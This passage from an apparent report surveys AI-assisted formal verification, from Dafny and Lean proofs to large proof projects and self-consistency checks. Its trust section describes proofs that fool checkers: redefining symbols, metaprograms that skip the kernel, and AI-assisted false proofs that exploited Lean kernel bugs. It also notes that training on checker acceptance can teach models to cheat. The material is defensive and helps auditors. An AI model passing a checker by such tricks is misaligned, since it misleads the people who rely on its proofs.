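When Dafny reports an error, the model has to work out from the message whether to repair the code or the annotation. Suppose the model had written "m := 0" at the start, which gives the wrong answer for [−5, −3, −7]. Dafny would report that the second clause might not hold before the loop, which points to a real bug. If the model had instead written the correct program but left out the third clause, Dafny would report that it couldn't prove the postcondition.

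### Two kinds of verifier

Dafny and Verus turn each part of such an argument into a logical formula and pass it to an SMT solver. For the third clause, in the case where the new number is larger, the solver looks for values that satisfy all of these conditions, where m′ is the new value of m:

- nums[k] ≤ m for every k < i
- nums[i] > m and m′ = nums[i]
- nums[j] > m′ for some j ≤ i

If j equals i, the last condition requires a number to be larger than itself. If j is less than i, then nums[j] ≤ m < m′. No values satisfy the conditions in either case, so the clause still holds after the pass. The programmer never writes this reasoning down but does have to supply the invariant. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) describes such annotations as a barrier for most software developers, who haven't studied formal logic. Its remedy is a tool in which a language model proposes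 annotations and Dafny tests them.

In Lean and Rocq the author builds the proof explicitly. The inequality just used, that x ≤ m and m < y together give x ≤ y, looks like this in Lean:

```
theorem step (x m y : ℤ) (h₁ : x ≤ m) (h₂ : m < y) : x ≤ y :=
  le_of_lt (lt_of_le_of_lt h₁ h₂)
```

The inner lemma combines the two assumptions into x < y, and the outer one weakens that to x ≤ y. The kernel checks that each lemma's inputs match what the lemma requires. Authors usually write *tactics*, commands that build such steps, and the tactic "omega" alone would prove this theorem. A harder theorem takes a series of tactics, and after each one Lean displays what remains to be proved. A model can use that display to choose its next step, whereas Dafny often reports only which clause the solver couldn't prove.

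Writing out a proof in a tool such as Lean works for almost any mathematics, including claims far beyond what an SMT solver can prove, but it takes much more work. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* calls such tools the most powerful and trustworthy in formal methods, but adds that even experts find writing the proofs slow and error-prone.

### What a failed search leaves open

In the example with the missing third clause, a solver could return nums = [5, 3, 7], i = 3 and m = 5 as a state that satisfies the remaining clauses but violates the postcondition. This state is a counterexample to the annotations, but the program never reaches it and gives the correct answer, 7, on [5, 3, 7].

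A search can also fail on a true claim for other reasons. The solver may run out of time, the model may not generate the right approach, or the proof may need a lemma that nobody has formalised. These failures are common. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the best prover couldn't confirm most of the specifications that experts had written. Fermat's Last Theorem, which Fermat wrote down around 1637, is the most famous example of a true claim that people repeatedly failed to prove. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that people submitted 621 incorrect proofs in the first year after a prize was announced in 1908.

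Disproving a property of a program requires an input that satisfies the precondition but produces an output that violates the postcondition. A theorem can be disproved by proving its negation. It therefore makes sense to use part of the budget to look for a counterexample. If the search finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, the result should be reported as "not proved".

### How often models succeed

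The vericoding benchmark, a baseline for September 2025, contains 12,504 formal specifications, of which 10,868 passed the quality checks for use in the experiments. One task is to add two binary numbers, each written as a list of 0s and 1s with the least significant digit first. The postcondition requires the result to be another such list whose value is the sum of the two inputs.

Off-the-shelf models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Success rates were lower for tools that leave more of the proof to the model, but the sets of tasks also differed. Of the 6,368 usable Lean tasks, 4,006 came from a single source with no counterpart in the other two languages, and some of these need several functions that work together, so the figures don't measure how much harder Lean is. Adding a description in ordinary language made no significant difference.

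Bursuc and colleagues also report results for an easier task in Dafny, where the program already exists and the model only has to prove it correct. The best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. They manually checked a random sample and found a handful of specifications with trivial solutions, so some of the successful proofs may establish little.

An acceptance rate from 2026 can be higher than 82% and still be weaker evidence of correctness. In the first experiment by Vempaty and colleagues, nearly all the samples that Dafny accepted had no postcondition, whereas the vericoding tests used a fixed specification. Comparing two such rates therefore requires knowing who wrote the postconditions.

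Other work from 2026 dealt with larger programs. Gloeckle and colleagues used hundreds of subagents to produce a verified Heapsort, far more computation than five attempts by one model would take. Larger programs also need many specifications. Theorem's *lf-lean* avoids writing them one at a time when the task is translating Rocq code into Lean. Its software reads the Rocq source and generates a theorem that any valid translation must satisfy. A model then writes the translation and the proof, and the software grades both against that theorem. This works because the original code serves as the specification, which also means that any mistake in the original carries over to the translation.

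### How many rounds a repair takes

Anyone who runs a repair loop has to decide how many attempts to pay for. Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, offer a formula. They divide the search into four stages: writing the code, getting it to compile, finding the invariants, and having the solver prove the result. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and after a failure the model tries the same stage again. A stage then takes 1/δ attempts on average, so the expected total is

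E[n] = 1/δ + 1/δ + 1/δ + 1/δ = 4/δ

If half of all attempts succeed, a search takes eight attempts on average, but 36% of searches take more than eight and about 1% take more than 16. If the stages differ in difficulty, the average is at most 4/δ, where δ is the success rate of the hardest stage.

The mathematics is simple and correct. The paper also concludes that the search is certain to succeed eventually if δ is greater than zero, but this conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions.

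The first assumption is that the model can find a proof. If no program can satisfy the specification, or if the program has a bug and cannot be changed, a sound verifier will never accept and δ is zero at the last stage. The same is true if the proof needs an idea that the model never produces. The theorem assumes that δ is above zero, but the user usually wants to find out whether it is.

The formula also uses one value of δ for every problem. Suppose half of a company's tasks have δ = 0.9 and half have δ = 0.1. The average is 0.5, for which the formula gives eight attempts per task. But the easy tasks take about 4.4 attempts and the hard ones 40, so the true average is about 22. Attempts at the same task also aren't independent. A model may repeat a mistake, which raises the total, or learn from the error message, which lowers it.

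Finally, the search in this model never moves backwards. In practice, a failed proof often reveals a bug, and the language model has to return to the code. If every failure at the solver stage restarted the search from the first stage, a search with δ = 0.5 would take 14 attempts on average instead of eight.

Dantas and colleagues report more than 90,000 trials that closely match the formula, and all of them reached a proof. These were simulations that drew the number of attempts at each stage from the same distribution that the theorem assumes, with δ between 0.1 and 0.9. They confirm the arithmetic, but they used no language model or verifier, so they are not evidence about how real searches behave. A developer can still use the formula for a rough budget after measuring success rates on similar tasks. Dantas and colleagues recommend continuing to measure the success rate, and clearing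 the model's context or changing its temperature if the rate falls below about 0.3.

### Proofs that 123 libraries don't crash

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic's security researchers and Theorem, a formal methods company, published the largest set of program proofs so far. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that AI has made bugs so easy to find and exploit that the standard defences are no longer enough, and that software now needs to be proved free of bugs.

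The team started from existing tests in Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which looks for crashes in open-source software by *fuzzing*, or running a small test program on enormous numbers of generated inputs. Each test program passes its input to some part of a library. Fuzzing finds many bugs, but it can't try every input, since there are more than 10²⁴ possible inputs of just ten bytes. The team automatically converted the test programs into formal specifications, and Claude then searched for proofs that cover all inputs.

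EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, Claude proved that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the code). The proofs cover inputs under 64 MB and apply to a mathematical model of the Linux operating system and of RISC-V, an open processor design.

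The proofs come to about 180 million lines of Rocq. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an account by a Russian technology site, reports roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. In human-written proofs, the ratio of proof to code was 8 to 1 for the CompCert compiler and, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), 23 to 1 for seL4. Both were written in higher-level languages, and one line of C usually becomes several machine instructions, so these ratios can't be compared directly with the 33 lines per instruction. In total, the new proofs are 3,000 times as long as the proof of the four-colour theorem, which took about 60,000 lines of Rocq according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).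 No person will read the new proofs, so confidence in them depends on the checker and the specification.

A large advantage of working on compiled code is that nobody had to rewrite the libraries in a language designed for proofs. The compiler also doesn't have to be trusted, because the proof is about its output. But each proof applies to only one compiled program. A new release, or a version for the processors in most laptops and phones, consists of different instructions and needs its own proof.

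The search also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them. One bug, in the widely used library libexpat, caused the library to write past the end of a block of memory on certain inputs, a kind of flaw that attackers often exploit. A proof attempt on faulty code gets stuck at the point where the property fails, so a specification that every program satisfied would not have exposed any bugs. These discoveries are therefore strong evidence that the specifications ruled out some programs.

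However, the guarantee covers only the parts of a library that the test programs use, and a library may have many functions that no test program calls. A decompression program that always returned an empty file would satisfy the specification, because it would not crash. According to OpenNET, the proofs also exclude problems caused by several threads running at once, dynamic linking (joining a program to its libraries when it starts) and faulty hardware. A headline such as "123 verified libraries" would therefore greatly overstate what the project proved. In the text of *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, Smith (2026) describes the result more carefully, as proofs of security properties in the libraries' compiled code.

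Two smaller parts of the project checked that code gives correct results, not only that it doesn't crash. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the format's published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and used Verus to prove that it matches a formal description of how Python behaves. That description could itself be wrong, so the team tested it by running more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 disagreements were all known edge cases.

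### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, published in 1995, was the first correct one. A formal version has to include every step the original omits and all the earlier mathematics it relies on. Kevin Buzzard's group at Imperial College London began a Lean version with other mathematicians in 2024 and expected it to take years.

In August 2026 Claude finished a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Without boilerplate, it has about 10.5 million. It uses about 29,500 theorems and, by Anthropic's count, about 533,000 supporting lemmas. Claude followed a published simplification of Wiles's argument, so the mathematics isn't new. In *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it in 11 days*, Buzzard told The Next Web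 that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

Early attempts failed. Dozens of agents made some progress and then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together well. The person who wrote the Galois post had met a smaller version of this problem, and had to act as Claude's project manager throughout. The Fermat effort succeeded after the agents moved to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that DAPLab (2026), the laboratory behind it, describes as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. It helped in three ways:

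- It kept a map of which statements depend on which others, so an agent could see what to prove next without remembering the whole project.
- It stored statements and proofs in separate files. An agent could use a theorem as soon as somebody had stated it, while another agent was still proving it, and Lean had less to recompile.
- It held a description of each theorem in ordinary language, which let agents find and reuse earlier results.

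People gave only occasional instructions about which theorem to do next. The work used about six billion output tokens from an internal model that Anthropic compares to Claude Fable 5.1. Including failed attempts, that is around 200,000 tokens for each theorem in the final proof, or 460 for each line. Smaller projects have needed far fewer resources. For example, agents running on three personal subscriptions took three days to formalise Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

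The specification, Fermat's Last Theorem, is unusually short and familiar for a proof of this size. A comparison program confirmed that the statement Claude proved matches the one already in Mathlib, and the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Readers still have to trust Lean itself. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reported a bug in Lean that made a bogus short proof of the same theorem appear to pass.

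### Models trained to prove each answer

Each proof so far concerns a program or theorem chosen in advance. Someone who asks a model many different questions would prefer a proof with every answer. Amit and colleagues, who gave the example of Bob and the algebra question, call a model that provides such proofs a *Self-Proving Model*. They train it to give an answer and then prove to a fixed checker that the answer is right.

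The idea comes from *interactive proofs*, which computer scientists have studied since 1985. A checker with limited computing power exchanges messages with a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. In a standard example, the prover claims that two networks of points and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The checker secretly picks one network at random, shuffles its labels and sends it to the prover, which has to say which one it was. A capable prover can always tell if the networks are different. If they are the same apart from their labels, even a powerful prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

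Soundness, as defined earlier, limits the chance that the checker accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does. It therefore holds even if the prover is badly trained or trying to deceive. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) pairs soundness with a looser form of completeness, in which the checker accepts the honest prover's case for a true claim with probability at least 1 − ε_c, where ε_c is the permitted error rate.

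Amit and colleagues tried their method on greatest common divisors. A small model learned to compute the largest whole number that divides two given numbers, and to prove the result. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the proof is a pair of multipliers, −1 and 3:

(−1) × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6

The checker confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation is correct. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left side of the equation, and therefore divides 6, so no common divisor is larger than 6. If the model answered 3, it could never produce a proof, because every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6. The checker uses no randomness and never accepts a wrong answer.

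Suppose a model gives the right divisor for 99 out of 100 pairs of numbers but supplies a valid proof for only 80. Its average accuracy is 99%, but a user can't tell from that figure which answer is wrong. With the proofs, the user knows that 80 particular answers are right. The other 20 include 19 right answers and one wrong one, and the user has to check those another way. More training can raise the number of answers that come with a proof, but the 80 already proved would stay certain even if the model got worse.

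If a checker uses randomness and the model is rarely right, many of the answers it accepts can still be wrong, as with the retries described earlier. More rounds of questions can make the soundness error small enough that this doesn't matter.

The main obstacle is that somebody has to design the proof system. The multipliers for common divisors come from a centuries-old theorem, and most questions for a language model have nothing comparable. Hammond and Adam-Day study tasks for which writing a formal specification is impractical, and they train the checker along with the prover. They test this on a small problem about matching networks and on judging whether code meets a plain-language description. A trained checker can handle a much wider range of questions, but its error rate is measured on examples, and even the worst result on those examples doesn't limit what a prover might get past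 it on a new one.

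## Deciding whether a machine-checked proof can be trusted

Having a model retry until a proof assistant accepts its proof is safe only if the proof assistant never accepts an invalid proof. Several faults discovered in 2026 let the proof assistant Lean accept proofs of false statements, and a Lean file can also mislead its reader when Lean itself has no fault. Anyone who receives a proof from a model therefore has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one and then audit the proof.

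The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs from malicious ones. The author of an honest proof is trying to write a valid proof but may make mistakes. A malicious proof is designed to trick the user, exploit bugs or compromise the computer, and the reference treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. A model can produce such a proof without any intent to harm. If developers train a model on whether Lean accepts its proofs, a trick that works earns the same reward as a real proof, and the trick may be easier to find when the statement is false or very hard to prove.

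### Opening the file safely

A Lean file can contain *metaprograms*, programs that Lean runs while it processes the file. Authors use them to add notation and tactics, but they can do almost anything the user's account allows, including changing the Lean installation. They run as soon as someone opens the file in a Lean editor or builds it. If a malicious file carries out a successful attack this way, no later check on that computer can be trusted.

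An auditor should do the quick checks in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can access, and keep a clean machine for the final check. Buzzard writes on Xena that he sandboxed the Fermat proof before compiling it because AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files.

### Four checks

Lean's guidance describes four checks, each more thorough than the last. The table gives the first one that reveals each kind of problem.

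| Problem with the proof | First check that reveals it |
|---|---|
| The theorem's own proof has a gap | Check marks in the editor |
| A lemma that the theorem uses has a gap | List of axioms |
| The author assumed something extra | List of axioms |
| The proof relies on the result of running compiled code | List of axioms |
| A metaprogram added a theorem without sending it to the kernel | lean4checker |
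| The file changes the meaning of a symbol in the statement | Comparator |
| The official kernel has a bug | Comparator with other kernels |

The editor shows two blue check marks next to a theorem when the kernel has accepted its proof. Building the file without errors or warnings also confirms that the kernel has accepted it. The marks don't appear if the proof is unfinished or contains the placeholder "sorry", but they do appear if the theorem depends on a lemma whose whole proof is "sorry".

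The second check exposes such a lemma. An axiom is a statement Lean accepts without proof, and Lean treats each "sorry" as an axiom. The command "#print axioms", followed by the theorem's name, lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through its lemmas. The axioms "propext", "Classical.choice" and "Quot.sound" are standard and harmless. The entry "sorryAx" means there is a gap in the proof or in a lemma it uses. A name containing "_native" means Lean ran compiled code and accepted the result without proof. Any other entry is an assumption the author added, and the theorem holds only if that assumption is sound.

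Trail of Bits' bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows why readers need to check the list of axioms a proof depends on. One of Lean's functions for cutting up text had a logical definition, used in proofs, and a faster compiled version. For one extreme input, the definition returned an empty text and the compiled version returned the entire original. Lean could therefore prove that the same text was both empty and not empty, and any statement follows from a contradiction. Lean marked the proof as checked, but the list of axioms had a fourth entry, beyond the usual three, for the compiled computation. The bug was not in the kernel. Lean's developers merged a fix for a related memory problem about three hours after the report and fixed the mismatch itself within five days.

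Some reputable tactics use compiled code to do large calculations quickly, so a "_native" entry isn't proof of cheating. An auditor who sees one must either trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel or ask for a proof that doesn't rely on the compiler.

The third check uses lean4checker, a program that reads the compiled files Lean stores after a build and sends their contents through the kernel again. This catches theorems that a metaprogram added to Lean's records without a kernel check, and some errors in Lean's bookkeeping. But lean4checker uses the same kernel, so it repeats any mistake the kernel makes. It also assumes that the compiled files have a valid format, and an attacker could supply files that don't.

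A file can pass all three checks and still prove something other than what it appears to prove. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives a two-line example. The first line redefines addition of natural numbers as multiplication, and the second proves "1 + 0 = 0". Lean correctly accepts the proof, because 1 × 0 = 0. A reader could easily miss such a redefinition in a file with thousands of lines.

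The fourth check, the comparator, deals with this by keeping the statement out of the model's hands:

1. On a trusted machine, the auditor writes a challenge file that contains the theorem statement, with "sorry" in place of the proof.
2. The comparator builds the model's file in a sandbox and exports the finished proof as plain data, which can't run code.
3. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the theorem matches the challenge, including every definition behind it, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
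4. It runs one or more kernels on the exported proof, and all of them must accept.

In Rute's example, the challenge would use ordinary addition, so the two statements would differ and the comparator would reject the file. For a possibly malicious proof, Lean's guidance is to use the "--paranoid" option, which uses several independently written kernels.

A pass can be trusted only if Lean's logic is sound, the comparator and its sandbox work, and no combination of bugs makes every kernel accept an invalid proof. The challenge file must also accurately express what the auditor meant. Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists further conditions, including that nobody has already compiled the model's file on the machine used for the check, since compiling it could have changed the challenge.

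### The kernel faults of July 2026

Two faults in Lean, fixed in July 2026, let a file prove "False", a statement from which every other statement follows. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers released a fix on 22 July. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), only a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit this fault. Such a program already had more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. The fault didn't affect the comparator, which isolates its kernels from metaprograms.

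The other fault was more serious because it did affect the comparator. It came to light through a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that Ramana Kumar published on 25 July. The conjecture, a famous open problem, is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The "disproof" contained no "sorry", and both the official kernel and nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust, accepted it.

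Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July. The developers pushed a fix one hour later and released it the same day. De Moura published a postmortem on 1 August, and skybrian's forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes its main passages. When an author defines certain new kinds of object, the kernel generates auxiliary definitions. In some cases these left out part of the original definition, and the kernel never checked that part. Lean normally catches the error earlier, when it translates the source text, so exploiting the bug required a metaprogram that passed the definition directly to the kernel.

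Nanoda did check the part that the official kernel skipped. But an outdated version of nanoda had an unrelated bug, and the disproof exploited both bugs by using an expression that the official kernel never checked and that this version of nanoda wrongly accepted. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix had come out a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report.

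A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official one because its developers had ported this part from the official code. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) urges anyone who checks possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

### More faults and more kernels

The developers then looked for similar problems. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from 10 August, lists several further fixes, including one more fault that affected comparator users unless they also ran a kernel such as nanoda. On 21 August another release fixed three faults that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describe them:

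- The kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons in a way that made some answers depend on the order of the questions. An OpenAI agent built two false proofs on this, and nanoda rejected both.
- The kernel skipped a safeguard when it couldn't work out whether an expression was a proposition. Nanoda accepted this false proof too, though Lean's developers believe that lean4lean doesn't have the fault.
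- A counter in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, could overflow on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory. This could corrupt the official kernel's memory. Kernels that don't use the runtime were safe.

The number of kernels matters less than whether they share mistakes. The official kernel and lean4lean would both have accepted the Collatz disproof, while the official kernel and nanoda both accepted the false proof about propositions. Current versions of all three would reject both proofs, if the developers are right about lean4lean.

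According to the May 2026 version of The Lean Language Reference, the comparator supported only the official kernel and nanoda. By December, Lean came with five kernels. The additions are lean4lean, which its developers have partly proved correct, and con-leche and con-ron, which the guidance lists as verified. The official kernel now also checks some of the definitions it generates.

The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of Lean kernels, had 36 entries in late November, including kernels written in Haskell, COBOL and TeX. Some entries were variants of the same program. Nine accepted at least one of the 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel rejected all 97 and accepted all 150 valid proofs, but the test can only include known tricks for getting a kernel to accept an invalid proof.

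Requiring every kernel to accept a proof also makes it more likely that a valid one will be rejected. The lean4lean version in the arena rejected seven of the valid proofs, including a large one on the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations. If the kernels disagree, the auditor needs to find out why before drawing a conclusion.

### What lies outside the proof

Someone who runs a proved program relies on more than the kernel. Lean-zip shows where faults can remain. Ten AI agents wrote this implementation of the zlib compression format and proved it correct. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original.

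Gopinathan (2026), in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, set a Claude agent to look for faults in lean-zip. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the agent gave up on learning that the code was verified. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran more than 105 million tests on generated inputs. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two other faults:

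- The part that reads ZIP archives believed whatever size a file claimed for its contents, so a 156-byte file could crash the program by making it request more memory than the machine had. Nobody had proved anything about this part.
- Lean's runtime miscalculated how much memory to reserve for extremely large sizes, and could then write past the end of the reserved block. Every Lean version up to that time had this fault.

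Proving more theorems about lean-zip's compression would not have prevented the second fault, because proofs about Lean programs assume that the runtime is correct. Gopinathan compares the result with a 2011 study of the CompCert compiler, which found bugs in the unverified front end and none in the verified optimisation passes. In both cases the proofs were reliable for the code they covered.

Kernels depend on outside code too. Lean uses the GMP library for arithmetic on very large numbers, and old versions of GMP have bugs that can make Lean accept wrong results in rare cases. Lean's portable Linux releases used one of those versions until August 2026. A kernel that doesn't use GMP would catch such an error.

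When code is written in a language other than the proof assistant's, the tool that translates it must also be trusted. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a project that converts cryptographic code from Rust into Lean, where AI systems then prove it correct. Lean's kernel catches invalid proofs, but if the converter changes what the code does, the proof is about a different program from the original.

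The no-crash proofs for 123 libraries depend on their model of the processor and the operating system, though not on a compiler. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026) mentions Rowhammer, an attack that exploits the physics of memory chips to change stored data. A proof based on a model in which memory keeps its contents doesn't cover this attack.

### What it takes to re-check a proof

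Buzzard's own computer quickly ran out of memory when he tried to compile the Fermat proof. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, where the proof compiled. A reader without such a machine has to rely on someone else's report that it compiles.

Re-checking a finished proof takes less work than compiling it, because the kernel doesn't have to run the tactics that built the proof. In the Lean Kernel Arena, the official kernel needed about 34 minutes of processor time and 9.9 GB of memory to check all of Mathlib. The fastest entry, nano-lean, took 63 seconds and 5 GB. The Fermat proof is more than five times as long as Mathlib, so the official kernel would need around three hours to check it if checking time grew in proportion to length. But somebody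 must first compile the source to produce the exported proof.

The comparator also used to be hard to set up. In a discussion between Rute and Henson (2025), Rute called the sandbox requirement "quite onerous" because it needed Linux and a programming language that nothing else in Lean's ecosystem uses. Lean's build tool now has a command for running the comparator.

People who check proofs in bulk may still prefer a faster checker. Axiom Math's *verify_proof* documents a service that assumes the Lean environment behaves correctly, and recommends slower, isolated checkers for untrusted code. A reasonable compromise is to filter attempts with a fast checker, then run the comparator on the proofs someone intends to rely on.

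### How much the faults lower confidence

These kernel faults do very little to lower trust in ordinary proofs. The faults that Selsam reported need deliberately constructed input, and the Collatz fault needed a metaprogram that bypassed Lean's usual checks. A mathematician who makes an honest mistake is very unlikely to trigger any of them. Old proofs can also be rechecked with the corrected kernels, and the official kernel still accepts all of Mathlib after the fixes. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too, so switching to another one wouldn't remove the risk.

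The alternative to machine checking is usually a human reader, who misses much simpler errors than a proof checker does. Buzzard reports that authors have withdrawn three of OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers because of a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code, and even a kernel with an obscure fault would almost certainly catch a sign error.

Proofs from models need more caution, and how much depends on the statement being proved. The earlier formula for the share of accepted answers that are wrong applies here. Suppose a kernel accepts one in 10,000 invalid proofs. If half the submitted proofs are valid, only about 0.01% of those it accepts are invalid. If just one in 1,000 is valid, as might happen with disproofs of a famous conjecture, the share rises to about 9%. These rates are invented, and a model that searches for faults in the kernel could raise the kernel's error rate considerably.

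Max and Thomas, who wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, have bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-generated proof will fool experts. Max wins if, within a year of September 2026, someone publishes one that passes the comparator and experienced Lean programmers take at least 48 hours to find the flaw. The flaw may be a subtly wrong statement or a bug in Lean. Max argues that training models to produce accepted proofs will teach some of them to cheat, and that people won't always notice.

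Thomas, who reviews Lean metaprograms professionally, also expects more faults and more cheating, but thinks that experts will find the flaw in time. The code needed to bypass Lean's checks is distinctive, and people who reviewed the Collatz disproof could see the cheating. Thomas worries most about a small exploit hidden in an enormous proof. Nobody can read 13 million lines, but the exported proof is plain data that software can search. Thomas suggests, among other things, writing every definition back out as ordinary Lean source to see which ones Lean rejects. The Collatz disproof would have failed this test.

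## Comparing several answers to the same question

For questions that no program can check directly, such as which protein a drug acts on, the simplest consistency check is to ask the model again and compare the answers. Researchers use the name "self-consistency" both for voting, where software returns the most common answer, and for treating disagreement among the answers as a warning that the model may be wrong.

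### Voting

Majority voting over a model's answers dates from 2022. Wang (2023), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had a model reason through each problem several times and took the most common final answer. This raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points. Voting works because different correct arguments lead to the same answer, while mistakes often lead to different ones.

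Voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each attempt is independently right with probability p. For an odd number of attempts k, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} C(k, j) p^j (1 − p)^(k−j)

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j attempts out of k. If p is 0.6, nine votes raise the chance of a right answer to 73%. If p is 0.4, they lower it to 27%.

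*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that majority voting lowered accuracy on the criteria a model usually misjudged. The model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged nine times whether agents' work met each of a list of yes-or-no criteria. On about a fifth of the criteria, most of the nine calls were wrong. For that group, a single call was right 10.5% of the time and a majority vote of seven calls was right 2.4% of the time. A vote of all nine was never right, but only because the group was defined as the criteria that most of the nine calls got wrong.

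Voting can raise a model's average accuracy while making it less likely to answer most problems correctly, because a few large gains can outweigh many smaller losses. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 hard science problems. Voting raised the Qwen model's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%, but lowered its chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the problems. The Llama model's average rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, but its chance of a right answer fell on 65.7% of the problems.

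If a model's most likely answer is wrong, drawing fewer samples doesn't solve the problem. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) points out that fewer samples make the vote noisier but don't change which answer is most likely. It recommends reporting how often voting helps and how often it harms. For methods that overrule the vote, *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) separately counts "rescues", which replace a wrong answer with a right one, and "regressions", which replace a right answer with a wrong one.

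### Disagreement as a warning

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) introduced a test that looks for disagreement between samples instead of selecting one of them. It compares each sentence of a text with further samples from the same model, assuming that invented details will vary between samples. The test needs only the model's text, so it works on models whose internal workings are secret. Its developers tried it on 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about individual people.

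Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, looked for what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. When they asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. Their measure, *semantic entropy*, counts meanings instead of wordings, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. The procedure has four steps:

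1. Draw several answers, often ten, at a temperature above zero.
2. If the answer is long, split it into claims, turn each claim into questions that it would answer, and have the model answer each question several times. Simply regenerating a biography wouldn't work, because one version might describe the person's family and the next their career.
3. Group the answers that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that if either is true, both are. The software compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.
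4. Score how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

If p_i is the share of answers in group i, the score is

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

Suppose a model gives ten answers to "What is the capital of Australia?", of which six are Canberra, three are Sydney and one is Melbourne. Then

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The unit is the nat because the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten different answers would score ln 10, or about 2.30. If the model answers "Sydney" ten times, there is one group with a share of 1, and H = −1 × ln 1 = 0, the same score as ten correct answers. The score also doesn't show which group is right, since six answers of Sydney and three of Canberra would give the same 0.90.

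Variants of the method can fail in other ways. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) tests individual claims by drawing 25 more answers, sorting them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and computing the entropy over these three groups. The entropy is zero when all 25 answers support the claim, but it is also zero when all 25 contradict it, which is the strongest evidence of inconsistency the test can produce. A tester should therefore also check which group the answers fall into.

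### Settings that change the score

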